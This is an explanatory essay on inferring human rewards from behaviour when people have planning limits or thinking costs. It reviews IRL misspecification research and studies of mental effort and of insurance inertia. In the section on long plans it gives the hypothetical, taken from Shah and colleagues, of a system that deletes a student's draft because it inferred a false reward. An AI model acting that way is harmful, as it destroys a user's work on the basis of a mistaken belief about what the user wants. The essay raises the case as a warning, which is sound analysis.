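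All three groups pruned about equally often, although pruning cost some of them money. Huys and colleagues conclude that large losses trigger pruning by reflex, whether or not it helps. This counts against a planner that weighs the cost of thinking against its benefit. However, each group had only about 15 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The study therefore separates a limit on planning from one kind of value, but it does not measure the cost of thinking.

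People with more symptoms of low mood, all within the healthy range, pruned more after large losses. This finding led to a later study, *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, which examined a theory linking pruning to the brain chemical serotonin. The study didn't measure neurochemistry, so it couldn't establish whether its depressed participants had altered serotonin function. It also mainly tested whether depression changes pruning, which is a separate question from whether pruning is distinct from loss aversion.

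Other kinds of value are harder to rule out than loss aversion. If a person stops searching with probability 0.3 at every step, each further payoff counts for 0.7 times as much as the one before, just as it would for someone who discounts later payoffs by a factor of 0.7 per step. The general tendency to stop in the model of Huys and colleagues is therefore indistinguishable from impatience. Similarly, pruning after losses is indistinguishable from enjoying a gain less when it follows a large loss. Both explanations predict the same button presses, and only our knowledge of money makes the second implausible, since the gains and losses simply add up to a total.

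## Whether a richer model of the person yields a more accurate reward

Felso and Huys and colleagues set the payoffs in their experiments, so they could rule out unusual preferences as an explanation for people's choices. An analyst who has to infer the reward can't do that. Adding a thinking cost to the model might correct a distortion in the inferred reward, or it might lead the analyst to mistake something the person values for a thinking cost. Researchers disagree about how much a richer model helps, partly because they measure success in different ways.

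Fit is how well the model predicts behaviour, including behaviour that the analyst didn't use to fit it. Reward error is the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. Performance is how much true reward an assistant earns by acting on the inferred reward. An analyst can measure fit in any study, but needs to know the true reward to measure reward error or performance.

### A better fit with a worse reward

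In the two-option example, A is worth 5, a good B is worth v, and looking at B costs c. The person discussed earlier has v = 8, c = 2 and β = 1, and values twice the money only 1.5 times as much. They look at B 38% of the time at ordinary payoffs and 56% at doubled payoffs. The analyst knows β but wrongly assumes that doubling the money doubles its value.

The table compares three models. Two of them fix the cost c in advance and fit only v, while the richer one fits both. The last column shows whether an assistant using the model would pay a fee of 1 to look at B on the person's behalf.

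| | Looking, ordinary payoffs | Looking, doubled payoffs | v | Pay the fee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 38% | 56% | 8 | Should |
| Cost fixed at 2 | 31% | 60% | 7.4 | Yes |
| Cost fixed at 1 | 40% | 55% | 6.2 | No |
| Cost fitted | 38% | 56% | 6.5 | No |

The richer model reproduces both rates exactly, so with enough data any comparison of fit will favor it. But its error in v is 1.5, against 0.6 for the model with the cost fixed at 2. It can't represent the falling value of money, so fitting it to the data lowers both v and c instead. The assistant also performs worse with the richer model. The information is worth 1.5 to the person, so paying the fee of 1 would leave them 0.5 better off than taking A unseen. The richer model estimates that the information is worth only 0.75, so its assistant declines to pay.

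Fitting the cost parameter improves the estimate of v if the fixed value was far enough off, and worsens it if the parameter ends up compensating for a mistake elsewhere in the model. For example, if the analyst had fixed the cost at 1, fitting it would have improved the estimate slightly, from 6.2 to 6.5. The analyst sees a better fit whether the estimate improves or worsens.

### Learning the whole planner from data

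The richest possible model learns the entire planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated demonstrators whose true rewards they knew. Their planner was a neural network that takes a maze and a map of its rewards and returns the probability of each move. If the rewards in some mazes are known, the researchers can adjust the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's moves in those mazes. To infer the rewards in other mazes, they can then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until it reproduces the moves there.

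Each maze was a 14 × 14 grid with rewards in seven squares. One demonstrator planned optimally and five had a bias: the Naive and Sophisticated discounters of Evans and colleagues, a myopic planner that saw only nearby rewards, and two that misjudged how reliably their moves would succeed. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

The researchers tried two ways of learning the planner from 8,000 demonstrations. In one, they supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of them and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, they supplied no rewards. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and rewards together. For comparison, they also inferred rewards with networks that imitated an optimal or softmax planner and never adapted to the demonstrator.

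Performance was scored as the percentage of the highest possible true reward that an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward. Across the twelve demonstrators, the learned planner averaged 89.5% with some known rewards and 86.4% without. The average was 79.7% when a softmax planner was assumed and 67.0% when an optimal one was assumed.

The whole advantage came from the noisy demonstrators. For the six without noise, the planner learned from known rewards and the assumption of optimality both averaged 86.6%. For the six with noise, the learned planner averaged 92.5% and the softmax assumption 84.8%. The myopic demonstrator is the closest of the twelve to a person with a planning budget. Without noise, the learned planner scored 81.0% on this demonstrator, slightly below the 82.8% from assuming optimality. With noise, the learned planner scored 95.6% and the softmax assumption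 90.8%.

Shah and colleagues also measured fit by predicting the demonstrator's moves after changing the maze's walls. The table shows both measures for the optimal demonstrator. In the first row, an exact planning calculation that assumes near-optimal behaviour replaces the neural network.

| Planner used in the inference | Moves predicted | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 25.7% | 98.1% |
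| Learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Learned with rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned with rewards, without that start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that best predicted the demonstrator's moves earned almost none of the reward, while the one that predicted them worst earned nearly all of it. This is partly because several moves are often equally good, so a planner can head for the right square and still differ from the demonstrator at many steps. The failure in the last row is more serious. When the planner and rewards are both learned from scratch, they only have to work together, so the numbers in the reward map can mean anything, including places to avoid. The score was 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that their particular biases contributed little to the failure.

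This experiment illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Starting from an optimal planner, a normative assumption of the kind they called for, raised the average score from 2.6% to 86.4%.

The exact calculation shows roughly how much modelling a limit could help. It earned 98.1% with the optimal demonstrator and 87.5% with the myopic one, so ignoring short-sightedness lowered the score by about 11 points. Using a neural network instead of an exact planner lowered it by about as much. Ignoring noise lowered it far more, to 8.7% with the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator.

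### When a known limit makes behaviour more informative

A person with a limit can be easier to learn from than a person without one, so modelling the limit can do more than undo the damage it causes. In the two-option example, suppose the person makes no errors in deciding whether to look. If looking costs nothing, they look for any v above 5, and the analyst learns nothing more about v. If looking costs 2 and the analyst knows this, the person looks only when (v − 5)/2 exceeds 2, so the analyst learns whether v is above 9.

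In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this with simulated agents. They altered the Bellman equation in eight ways, for example by shortening the planning horizon, discounting the future more steeply or exaggerating the chance of good outcomes. They watched each agent act in 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards. They measured error by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the analyst gives to the true reward. It is 0 for an analyst who is certain and right, and 4.2 for one who considers all 64 rewards equally likely.

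When the analyst knew exactly how the person was irrational, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality allowed better inference than rational behaviour for at least one degree of severity. Many other degrees, particularly the extreme ones, made inference worse. So limits can help inference, but this result gives no reason to think that people's actual limits do.

In a driving task, a simulated driver merged into traffic while planning 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. There were four possible rewards, so an analyst who ignored the driving would have a log loss of 1.386. The last two columns come from a different algorithm, which returns a single best estimate of the reward.

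| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity to true reward | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who planned furthest ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the analyst could learn almost nothing about the reward from the merge. When drivers planned less far ahead, one who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, while one who cared less merged normally.

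The horizon of 3 gave the most accurate reward, but the horizon of 5 gave the highest return. The table has no error bars, so this difference could be noise. A reward with a similarity of only 0.350 still earned a return of 0.856. When most rewards lead to the same manoeuvre, an assistant can perform well with a reward that is badly wrong, and the error will affect its driving only on a different road.

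Chan and colleagues then gave the analyst the wrong model. They found that treating a biased agent as a softmax planner could be worse than ignoring its behaviour altogether. The driver who never compares roads is an example. After ten trips, the softmax analyst puts the odds of the driver's true reward at 1 to 22,000, a log loss of 10. Ignoring the trips and giving the two rewards equal probability has a log loss of 0.69.

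A roughly correct model was often good enough. In many cases, an analyst who knew the kind of bias but had the wrong severity still did much better than one who assumed softmax. So did an analyst who mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse. This supports modelling people's limits even when the details are uncertain. But every agent had roughly the kind of bias that the analyst modelled, and the analyst was either told its severity or assumed one. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when the analyst must infer the limit and the reward together.

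### A fitted limit that the person doesn't have

Fitting a planning limit to someone's decisions can also improve results when the person has no such limit. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) simulated experts who planned perfectly with a discount factor of 0.99. They inferred a reward from some of each expert's decisions while assuming various lower discount factors, then counted the states in which the resulting policy differed from the expert's.

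They used four kinds of grid task, with ten environments of each kind. With both algorithms they tried, the best assumed discount factor was below the true 0.99 in every task and for every amount of data. They also showed that an analyst can find a good discount factor from the expert's decisions alone, by fitting the reward to 80% of the decisions under each of 20 discount factors and keeping the one that best predicts the other 20%. This did nearly as well as choosing the discount factor with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

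Xu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. With little data, a far-sighted model can overfit, because a distant reward can explain almost any pattern of early moves. A short-sighted model overfits less but plans worse. They prove a bound on the lost value that is the sum of two terms. If γ is the true discount factor, g the assumed one and R the largest reward, the planning term is

R(γ − g) / [(1 − γ)(1 − g)]

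The estimation term shrinks with more data and is proportional to 2R/(1 − g)². With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, lowering g from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts that multiplier from 20,000 to 200. It also raises the planning term from 0 to 90. No policy can lose more than 100 in total, so the bound shows the direction of each effect but is too loose to predict the best g.

Part of the explanation is also doubtful. The proof relies on counting the policies that could be optimal for some reward, and it takes this count to be one when g = 0. But if rewards can depend freely on actions, any policy is optimal at g = 0 under a reward that gives 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. The count is right only if all candidate rewards agree on the best immediate action in each state. The experimental results don't depend on this argument.

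These results matter for anyone who interprets a fitted limit as a fact about a person. Analysts usually guard against overfitting by checking predictions on data left out of the fit, but here that check would favour a short-sighted model of an expert who wasn't short-sighted. The study also measured success by agreement with the expert's actions, which is sensible when the expert is perfect. If the expert had real limits, a model would score higher on this measure by copying their mistakes.

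### How reward error grows with model error

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that under certain conditions it does:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/k) × model error

Model error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and those the model predicts at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person meets. If a person picks each of two options half the time and the model predicts 73% for one of them, the divergence is 0.12. The number k measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as the reward parameters move away from their best values.

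A model can fit better without having a smaller model error of this kind. In the table of three models above, the model with the cost fixed at 2 and the one with a fitted cost have the same model error. At the true values, v = 8 and c = 2, both predict that the person looks 73% of the time when payoffs are doubled, but the person actually looks 56% of the time. The model with the fitted cost fits better only because it can move away from the true values. It also has a smaller k, because it can lower v and c together with less effect on its predictions, so its guarantee is weaker.

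If the payoffs never vary, many pairs of v and c fit equally well, so k is zero for an analyst who fits both, and the theorem gives no bound. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the data identify the reward. Their guarantee is therefore useful to an analyst who already knows the thinking cost or has data that separate it from value.

The guarantee can be loose even then. If the person's discount factor is γ and the analyst assumes γ′, the paper bounds the model error by

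2nR |γ′ − γ| / [(1 − γ′)(1 − γ)]

where n is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the bound is 40, hundreds of times the 0.12 in the example above.

The experiments were more encouraging: small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward, both in three grid mazes and in the computer game Lunar Lander. In the mazes, the unknown reward was the value of reaching a goal, and the simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too much. In Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad.

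Hong and colleagues also collected landing attempts from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these people, then inferred the landing pad's position using models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal pilot. The reward error was smaller when the imitation policy had more weight in the mix. Because the researchers knew where the pad was, they could directly check a reward inferred from human behaviour, which few of the studies of human limits do.

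This was a favourable test, however, because only one number was unknown and each change moved the model directly towards how these people actually flew. An analyst who adds a thinking cost has no known right answer to guide the change.

The paper also proves that, for any set of observed continuous actions, such as steering angles, there could be a person who behaves almost identically to the model but whose reward the analyst gets badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by making their behaviour differ from the model's only in tiny intervals around the exact actions the analyst recorded. Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, which seems right.

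### Which errors an inference can survive

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that inference can also fail badly without such a contrived person. They first identify which errors in a reward are harmless. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, multiplication by a positive number, or changes that leave the average reward of each action the same.

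Let f be the planner that the analyst assumes and g the person's actual planner. Provided that f itself leaves only harmless ambiguity, the inference survives the difference between them if and only if

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

where t is some harmless change to the reward. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the assumed planner would with a harmlessly altered reward.

A wrong temperature passes this test for an ordinary softmax planner, because it only rescales the reward. The test is harder to pass when the model includes a cost of thinking. Suppose the person has v = 8, c = 2 and β = 2, and the analyst correctly fixes c at 2 but assumes β = 1. The log-odds of looking are −1, so the analyst infers v = 7 instead of 8. Rescaling the rewards and c together might have been harmless, but c is fixed at 2 and A's value is fixed at 5.

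Their later work allows for degrees of error, so it needs a way to measure how far apart two rewards are. The obvious measure, which Hong and colleagues also build on, is the square root of the summed squared differences. It can mislead because the distance may be large even when the decisions are the same, as when a reward is multiplied by 1,000. Changing a reward from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses the decision, yet the distance between the two is tiny.

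In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards that ignores differences with no effect on how the rewards rank policies. They replace each reward with the version that has the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ from it only by shaping or by changes that keep each action's average reward the same. They then rescale that version to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the ordinary distance between their rescaled versions. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if one is the reverse of the other.

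They then define what it means for an assumed planner f to tolerate a real planner g with an error of at most ε:

1. Whenever f with one reward and g with another produce the same behaviour, the two rewards are within ε of each other.
2. Whenever f produces the same behaviour from two rewards, those rewards are also within ε of each other.
3. The assumed planner can produce every behaviour that the real one can.
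4. The two planners differ for at least one reward.

The first condition is the important one because it limits the error when the analyst matches the observed behaviour perfectly. The second requires the inference to work when the model is right.

We can apply these conditions to a wrong thinking cost in the two-option example, using the error in v as the distance. If the true cost is c and the analyst assumes c′, the value that matches the behaviour is

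v′ = v + 2(c′ − c)

Each unit of error in the cost therefore shifts v by 2, so a nearly correct cost gives a nearly correct reward. If the third condition fails, that helps the analyst notice the problem. For example, someone with v = 6 and c = 2 looks 18% of the time, but a model with a cost of 1 predicts at least 27% for any v above 5. If v is 8 instead, the analyst infers 6 with a perfect fit and no sign of the problem.

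A wrong discount factor can do much more damage. Suppose a driver has γ = 0.9, the analyst assumes 0.91, and the real rewards are all around 1. Under the analyst's model, adding 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward is harmless shaping and so doesn't affect the fit. But we can rewrite it as

[0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

For the real driver, only the part in brackets is harmless. If Φ is 1,000 at the seaside and 0 elsewhere, the remaining part is a bonus of 10 for every step that ends at the seaside. If Φ is −1,000 there, it is a penalty of 10. The bonus and the penalty fit the driver's behaviour equally well, and both are much larger than anything he really cares about. The inference fails the second condition because rewards that are equivalent for the assumed planner are far apart for the real driver.

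This helps explain how Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, could conclude that even a slightly wrong discount factor can cause very large reward errors. The damage depends on how the assistant uses the reward. An assistant that plans for the same roads with the same wrong discount factor of 0.91 ignores the seaside bonus, as the model does. One that corrects the discount factor to 0.9 but keeps the inferred reward will drive to the sea.

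Skalse and Abate's results conflict less with those of Hong and colleagues than they seem to, because the two papers address different questions. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a reward can be while still matching the behaviour, whereas Hong and colleagues ask how wrong the best estimate will be once other assumptions have removed the ambiguity. Only one number was unknown in Hong and colleagues' mazes, so the estimate could not include a seaside bonus, and an algorithm that prefers small rewards would also avoid adding one. An analyst who knows neither value nor thinking cost faces the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe, unless the data include changes in stakes or fees.

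### Small errors and long plans

A wrong model of a person's limits is more dangerous when the person is carrying out a long plan. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks, but misses the deadline because the work takes longer than expected. An analyst whose model allows for hyperbolic discounting but not for bad forecasts might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a system acting on that inferred reward could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

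They cite a 2017 post by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*, to support the warning that assuming the wrong kind of limit can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Adding a limit to the model didn't help here because it was the wrong limit.

Long plans also magnify errors in the size of a limit. Suppose someone gives up an evening worth 1 to them to study for an exam 30 days away, and their discount factor is 0.99 per day. Since 0.99³⁰ is about 0.74, studying is worthwhile if it adds at least 1.35 to the value of their result. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.95 gets 0.21 instead of 0.74 and concludes that studying must add at least 4.7, about three and a half times the correct figure. If the exam were tomorrow, the same mistake would change the answer by only 4%.

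If the analyst already knows that the evening of studying adds 1.5 to the value of the result, they will instead mistake the person's patience for a liking for study. Under the assumed discount factor, this future benefit is worth only 0.32 today, so the model can explain the studying only if the person loses no more than 0.32 by giving up the evening.

### Tests that infer both and check the reward

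These experiments used short horizons, steep discounting, false beliefs and noise. None included a thinking cost in the sense of a penalty for each step of reasoning.

| Study | Reward | Planner or limit | Whose behaviour | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Inferred | Learned or assumed | Simulated | Performance |
| Chan and colleagues | Inferred from a short list | Assumed, rightly or wrongly | Simulated | Reward accuracy; performance in the driving task |
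| Hong and colleagues | One number inferred | Assumed, with varying error | Simulated agents and ten people | Reward error |
| Xu and colleagues | Inferred | Discount factor chosen by prediction | Simulated experts without limits | Agreement with the expert's actions |

To settle the dispute over cost parameters, a researcher would need to hide a known reward, infer it from the same behaviour with and without a thinking cost in the model, and compare the results on fit, reward error and performance. Jacob and colleagues' maze experiment came close but did not compare the inferred rewards. Yao and colleagues tested the rewards they inferred, but the unknown limit in their model was a discount factor, not a thinking cost.

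The 2025 and 2026 studies of limited planners in the earlier sections don't provide this test either, because each took the reward or the limits as given.

Felso's game already provides most of what the test requires, because its fee and payoffs are known. An analyst could treat the value of the payoffs at the edge of the web as unknown, infer it from the clicks with and without the five planning costs in the model, and compare both estimates with the amounts Felso paid. The players' choice of route could serve as a separate check, since they make it after paying for whatever they looked at.

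## Whether the cost of thinking is itself something people value

Comparing an inferred reward with the amounts Felso paid would show how well the method recovers the value of money, but not whether players also care about the effort of planning. Someone may hate an afternoon of arithmetic in the same way they hate an afternoon of ironing. A description of what they want would include their dislike of ironing, so their dislike of arithmetic may belong there too.

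A saver might be in her employer's default pension plan when another plan would be worth 300 more to her. Finding this out would take an afternoon of work, which she would pay 400 to avoid, so she never compares the plans.

### An obstacle or a dislike

One view is that the 400 cost of thinking is a constraint that keeps the saver from getting what she wants, so an analyst should remove it from the recovered reward. She would think about pensions only to end up with a good one, and she would take the answer if someone gave it to her. Her case suits this view because an assistant could compare the plans for her with almost no effort. The assistant would need to account for the 300 by which she would prefer the other plan, but not for her dislike of arithmetic.

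The other view is that disliking mental effort is a preference like any other. People give up money to avoid effort, and *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) cites an experiment in which people sometimes chose physical pain over mental effort. Suppose a man turns down a better-paid job because it would mean hard thinking all day. An assistant that treated this dislike as an obstacle would urge him to take the job, and if he took it, he would have to do that thinking for years.

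The two views often recommend the same thing. If an assistant compares the plans for the saver, she gains 300 on either view. But the views disagree if her employer makes her compare them herself, because she then gains 300 if the effort doesn't count and loses 100 if it does. So an analyst should estimate the cost of thinking and keep it separate from the reward, because whether it matters depends on who will do the thinking.

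### Making the computation free

To find out which part of a choice comes from the cost of thinking, an analyst can give the person the result of the computation, change nothing else, and see whether the choice changes. Suppose the saver reads a short comparison that she trusts. If she switches, her original choice didn't reflect any liking for the default plan. If she stays, the default plan probably has some value to her that the analyst missed, such as a fund that avoids tobacco companies.

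This test can even distinguish v = 6 from v = 8 in the two-option example. A person who learns that B is good without having to think takes it in either case. But if the analyst then puts a price on B, the person with v = 8 will pay up to 3 to have it instead of A, and the person with v = 6 will pay only up to 1. The analyst can therefore find v without assuming anything about how thinking costs vary.

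In practice, using the result always takes some effort. The saver still has to read the comparison, decide whether to trust it and fill in a form, so she may stay in the default plan even though she would prefer the other one. She may also switch only because her employer seems to be telling her to. Presenting the facts without a recommendation reduces that pressure but leaves her more to work out herself.

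The test runs into a different problem with a chess player who enjoys working out his moves. Suppose a chess program offers him the best move, and it is the one he would have found after ten minutes. He chooses the same move either way, so an analyst who looks only at the move can't tell how he feels about those ten minutes. The analyst also has to ask whether he wants the program's answer, which he doesn't, because he enjoys finding the move himself.

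Let w be the value to him of playing a good move, m the extra satisfaction of finding it himself, and e the unpleasantness of the effort. He compares

w + m − e

with w, and refuses the program's help whenever m is greater than e. If he would pay 2 to keep the program switched off, then m − e is 2. He might get 5 from the satisfaction and lose 3 to the effort, or he might get 2 from the satisfaction and not mind the effort at all. He might also simply enjoy the effort, which would make e negative. This is the tie between v and c again, although the computation is now free.

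A third person refuses a free recommendation because she wants to decide for herself. She never sees the recommendation, so the analyst has no second choice to compare with her first. The analyst can learn more by offering the help in pieces. If she accepts a calculator and a table of fees but refuses the recommendation, she is willing to give up the arithmetic. She may still be refusing the recommendation because she distrusts the adviser, in which case evidence of the adviser's good record should change her mind. If no record would change it, she probably values making the decision herself.

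Suppose a woman refuses to hear a recommendation, but someone tells her anyway and she follows it. The analyst learns which option she ranks higher but can't conclude that she is better off, because she wanted to reach the answer herself. Treating her refusal as an error would be a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### How unpleasant thinking is

Most studies of mental effort observe what people choose. David and colleagues wanted to know how effort feels, so they combined 170 studies in which people had rated a task on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that asks, among other things, how hard they had to work and how frustrated they felt. The studies covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people, and included flight simulators, surgical tools and ordinary laboratory tasks.

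Each additional point of rated effort was associated with 0.85 more points of frustration (95% interval 0.73 to 0.96). The researchers tested 15 features of the tasks and the people, including education, work experience, feedback and control over the work. Only continent significantly changed this association, which was weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America, but still clear. Average frustration was 34.6 out of 100, so people didn't find the typical task very unpleasant.

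David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently aversive, which goes somewhat beyond these data. They compared group averages, and harder tasks can be more frustrating on average even if the people who try hardest at each one are the least frustrated. Nobody manipulated effort, so something else could have caused the ratings of both effort and frustration. Pay depended on performance in only 11 tasks, so people may have felt badly paid for demanding ones. David and colleagues say they cannot rule out this explanation.

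Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, add that the effort question measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely someone thinks. They also doubt whether the studies included thinking that people had started by choice, for which theories of intrinsic motivation predict the opposite association. The second objection matters more for the chess player, who started his own game, than for the saver, since few people compare pension plans because they enjoy it.

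Even taken at face value, the ratings show only that thinking tends to have a cost, not how large that cost is in units of reward, because nobody asked these people how much reward they would give up to avoid one point of frustration.

### When effort adds value

In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) accept that people and animals usually avoid effort, and that people will take a smaller reward to escape it. They also collect evidence that effort can add value, and they distinguish valuing the effort from valuing its product. The "IKEA effect" concerns the product, since people will pay more for an object they assembled themselves than for an identical one someone else built. Learned industriousness concerns the effort itself. College students and children rewarded for completing demanding tasks later persisted longer at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy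 ones.

The IKEA effect, people's tendency to value things more when they have built them, is a problem for the free-computation test, which assumes that the outcome is worth the same whoever did the work. Suppose a shelf is worth 50 to someone if it comes assembled and 60 if he builds it, and building it costs him 15 in effort. If he foresees that he will value the shelf more after building it, he will pay 50 for the assembled shelf and 45 for the kit. An analyst who attributes the whole difference to effort will put its cost at 5 instead of 15. If he doesn't foresee this, he will pay only 35 for the kit, and the analyst will get the right cost. The same could happen with a pension plan that someone has chosen carefully, although studies of shelves are weaker evidence about pension plans than about shelves.

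People also choose effort to escape boredom. Inzlicht and colleagues point out that a bored person may not need effort, since a task that is just as easy as the boring one but offers more reward or new information could also help. Someone who does number puzzles on a long train journey may want something to do, and might be just as happy with a magazine.

David and colleagues think people play chess "despite the effort, not because of it". In their view, the effort is unpleasant, but players' enjoyment of winning, improving and feeling competent outweighs it. People with a high need for cognition, who seek out demanding thought, may value such rewards more or get them more often. Inzlicht and colleagues instead describe some of these people as enjoying mental effort for its own sake. The chess player's decision to play fits both accounts, since David and colleagues say that e in his sum is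 positive but smaller than m, while Inzlicht and colleagues allow e to be negative.

Measurements taken during the effort could help. David and colleagues cite work linking mental effort to tension in a facial muscle associated with negative feelings, which is some evidence that e is positive. But if a player frowns and also reports enjoying himself, the analyst still has to decide which to count.

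Another argument, published in Neuroscience News, is that people dislike wasted effort but not effort itself. On this account, they prefer the easier path only when the rewards are equal, and stop preferring it once the benefits justify the work. But people who dislike effort itself would also work if the benefits were large enough, so their willingness to work doesn't show that they dislike only wasted effort. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that people accept smaller rewards to avoid effort.

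The disagreement matters to anyone who offers to do people's thinking for them. In an article from Radboud University, Bijleveld predicts that generative AI will spare people some unpleasant mental work but also make the results less rewarding, because people put less effort into them. If he is right, an assistant that treats all thinking as a burden will sometimes take away something its user valued.

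### Effort as a missed opportunity

Thinking might be costly because it stops people from doing something else with their minds. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) propose this in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, as an alternative to the idea that effort uses up a physical resource. A person can use the mental mechanisms for planning and self-control on only a few tasks at once, so using them on one task means giving up their next best use. In their model, the feeling of effort reflects the value of that next best use and pushes the person towards it.

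On this account, the saver's 400 is what she could otherwise have got from the afternoon, not a fixed property of her mind or a basic dislike of thinking. The cost would be much lower if she were in a waiting room with nothing else to do, so an analyst who measured it there would predict her behaviour at home badly. The account also supports the constraint view, because the cost consists of other rewards she gives up, and she keeps those rewards if someone else does the comparison.

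The thinking cost might also rise with the stakes for a reason other than stress. Suppose that looking at B uses time the person could spend on other rounds of the same paid game. Doubling every payoff then doubles the value of that time. At the higher stakes, looking has a net value of −1 for both the person with v = 8 and c = 2 and the person with v = 6 and c = 1, so at β = 1 both look 27% of the time. Their choices remain identical at any stakes. An experimenter can avoid this by raising the payoffs only in occasional rounds, which leaves the value of time in the other rounds unchanged.

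Psychologists have not settled on this explanation. David and colleagues also list the possibility that effort has some biological cost in the brain, which would exist even if the person had nothing better to do.

### What inertia costs in health insurance

Economists face this problem whenever people stay in a plan that seems worse for them. *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2011) studied a large firm that changed its health plans and made its employees choose again. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their old plan even if its price had changed. Handel had no independent measure of what the employees wanted, and inferred their health risks, their attitudes to risk and the size of their inertia from the plans' terms, their choices and their medical claims.

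On average, employees behaved as if changing plans cost them about $2,000. The working paper's title uses the term "switching costs" for this, but the title of the version published in 2013 uses "inertia", a word that leaves open whether anyone really bears a cost.

The difference matters for policy. Suppose another plan would be worth $1,500 more to an employee this year, and the firm makes her compare the plans and switch. If the whole $2,000 is effort and trouble that she really goes through, she loses $500. If she had simply not been paying attention, she gains $1,500. If a fraction k of the $2,000 is real, her gain is

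1,500 − 2,000k

which is positive as long as k is below 75%. Choices alone don't reveal k, but its size can be judged roughly. If comparing plans and filling in the forms takes five hours, a real cost of $2,000 would come to $400 an hour. That is implausibly high for most employees, so much of the inertia probably comes from inattention or from not knowing how much they could save.

Handel also simulated a policy of giving employees information that would reduce their inertia. With prices held fixed, the policy made employees better off. But better choices sorted healthy and sick employees into different plans, which changed the plans' costs and therefore their prices. When Handel let prices adjust, the policy reduced welfare and doubled the existing loss from this sorting, known as adverse selection. Even an adviser who knows exactly what each employee wants could therefore leave them worse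 off overall.

In other markets, eliminating inertia can raise welfare. Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky, in *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, studied California's public insurance exchange, where four firms dominate. They estimated that inertia costs equaled 44% of the average premium. Eliminating inertia made adverse selection worse there too, but it also forced insurers to compete. Average premiums fell by 13.2%, and welfare rose by $902 per person a year.

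### When a choice shows what is good for someone

*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) shows how further choices can sometimes reveal that an earlier one was a mistake. If someone who cares only about the money would rather bet on one event than on another for the same prize, they presumably think the first is more likely. If they are wrong about the odds, the analyst can explain what they did by a false belief instead of inventing a preference.

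The same approach could help with pensions. Suppose a different saver also skips a comparison that would gain him 300, and his bets show that he expects to gain only 50. His refusal then shows that the comparison costs him at least 50. An analyst who assumed the saver knew the true gain would put the cost at 300 or more, and might conclude that he hated thinking about money.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start from a more cautious rule. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. The rule ranks neither plan above the other for the saver in the default plan, because she chooses the default when nobody has compared the plans for her and the other plan when someone has.

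To get a ranking, an analyst has to set one of those choices aside. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when evidence about how the person decided shows that they misunderstood their options. An analyst who sees her effort as an obstacle would discard the choice she made without comparing the plans. If the analyst instead sees it as a preference, that choice stays, because she knew she hadn't compared the plans and had decided that doing so wasn't worth an afternoon.
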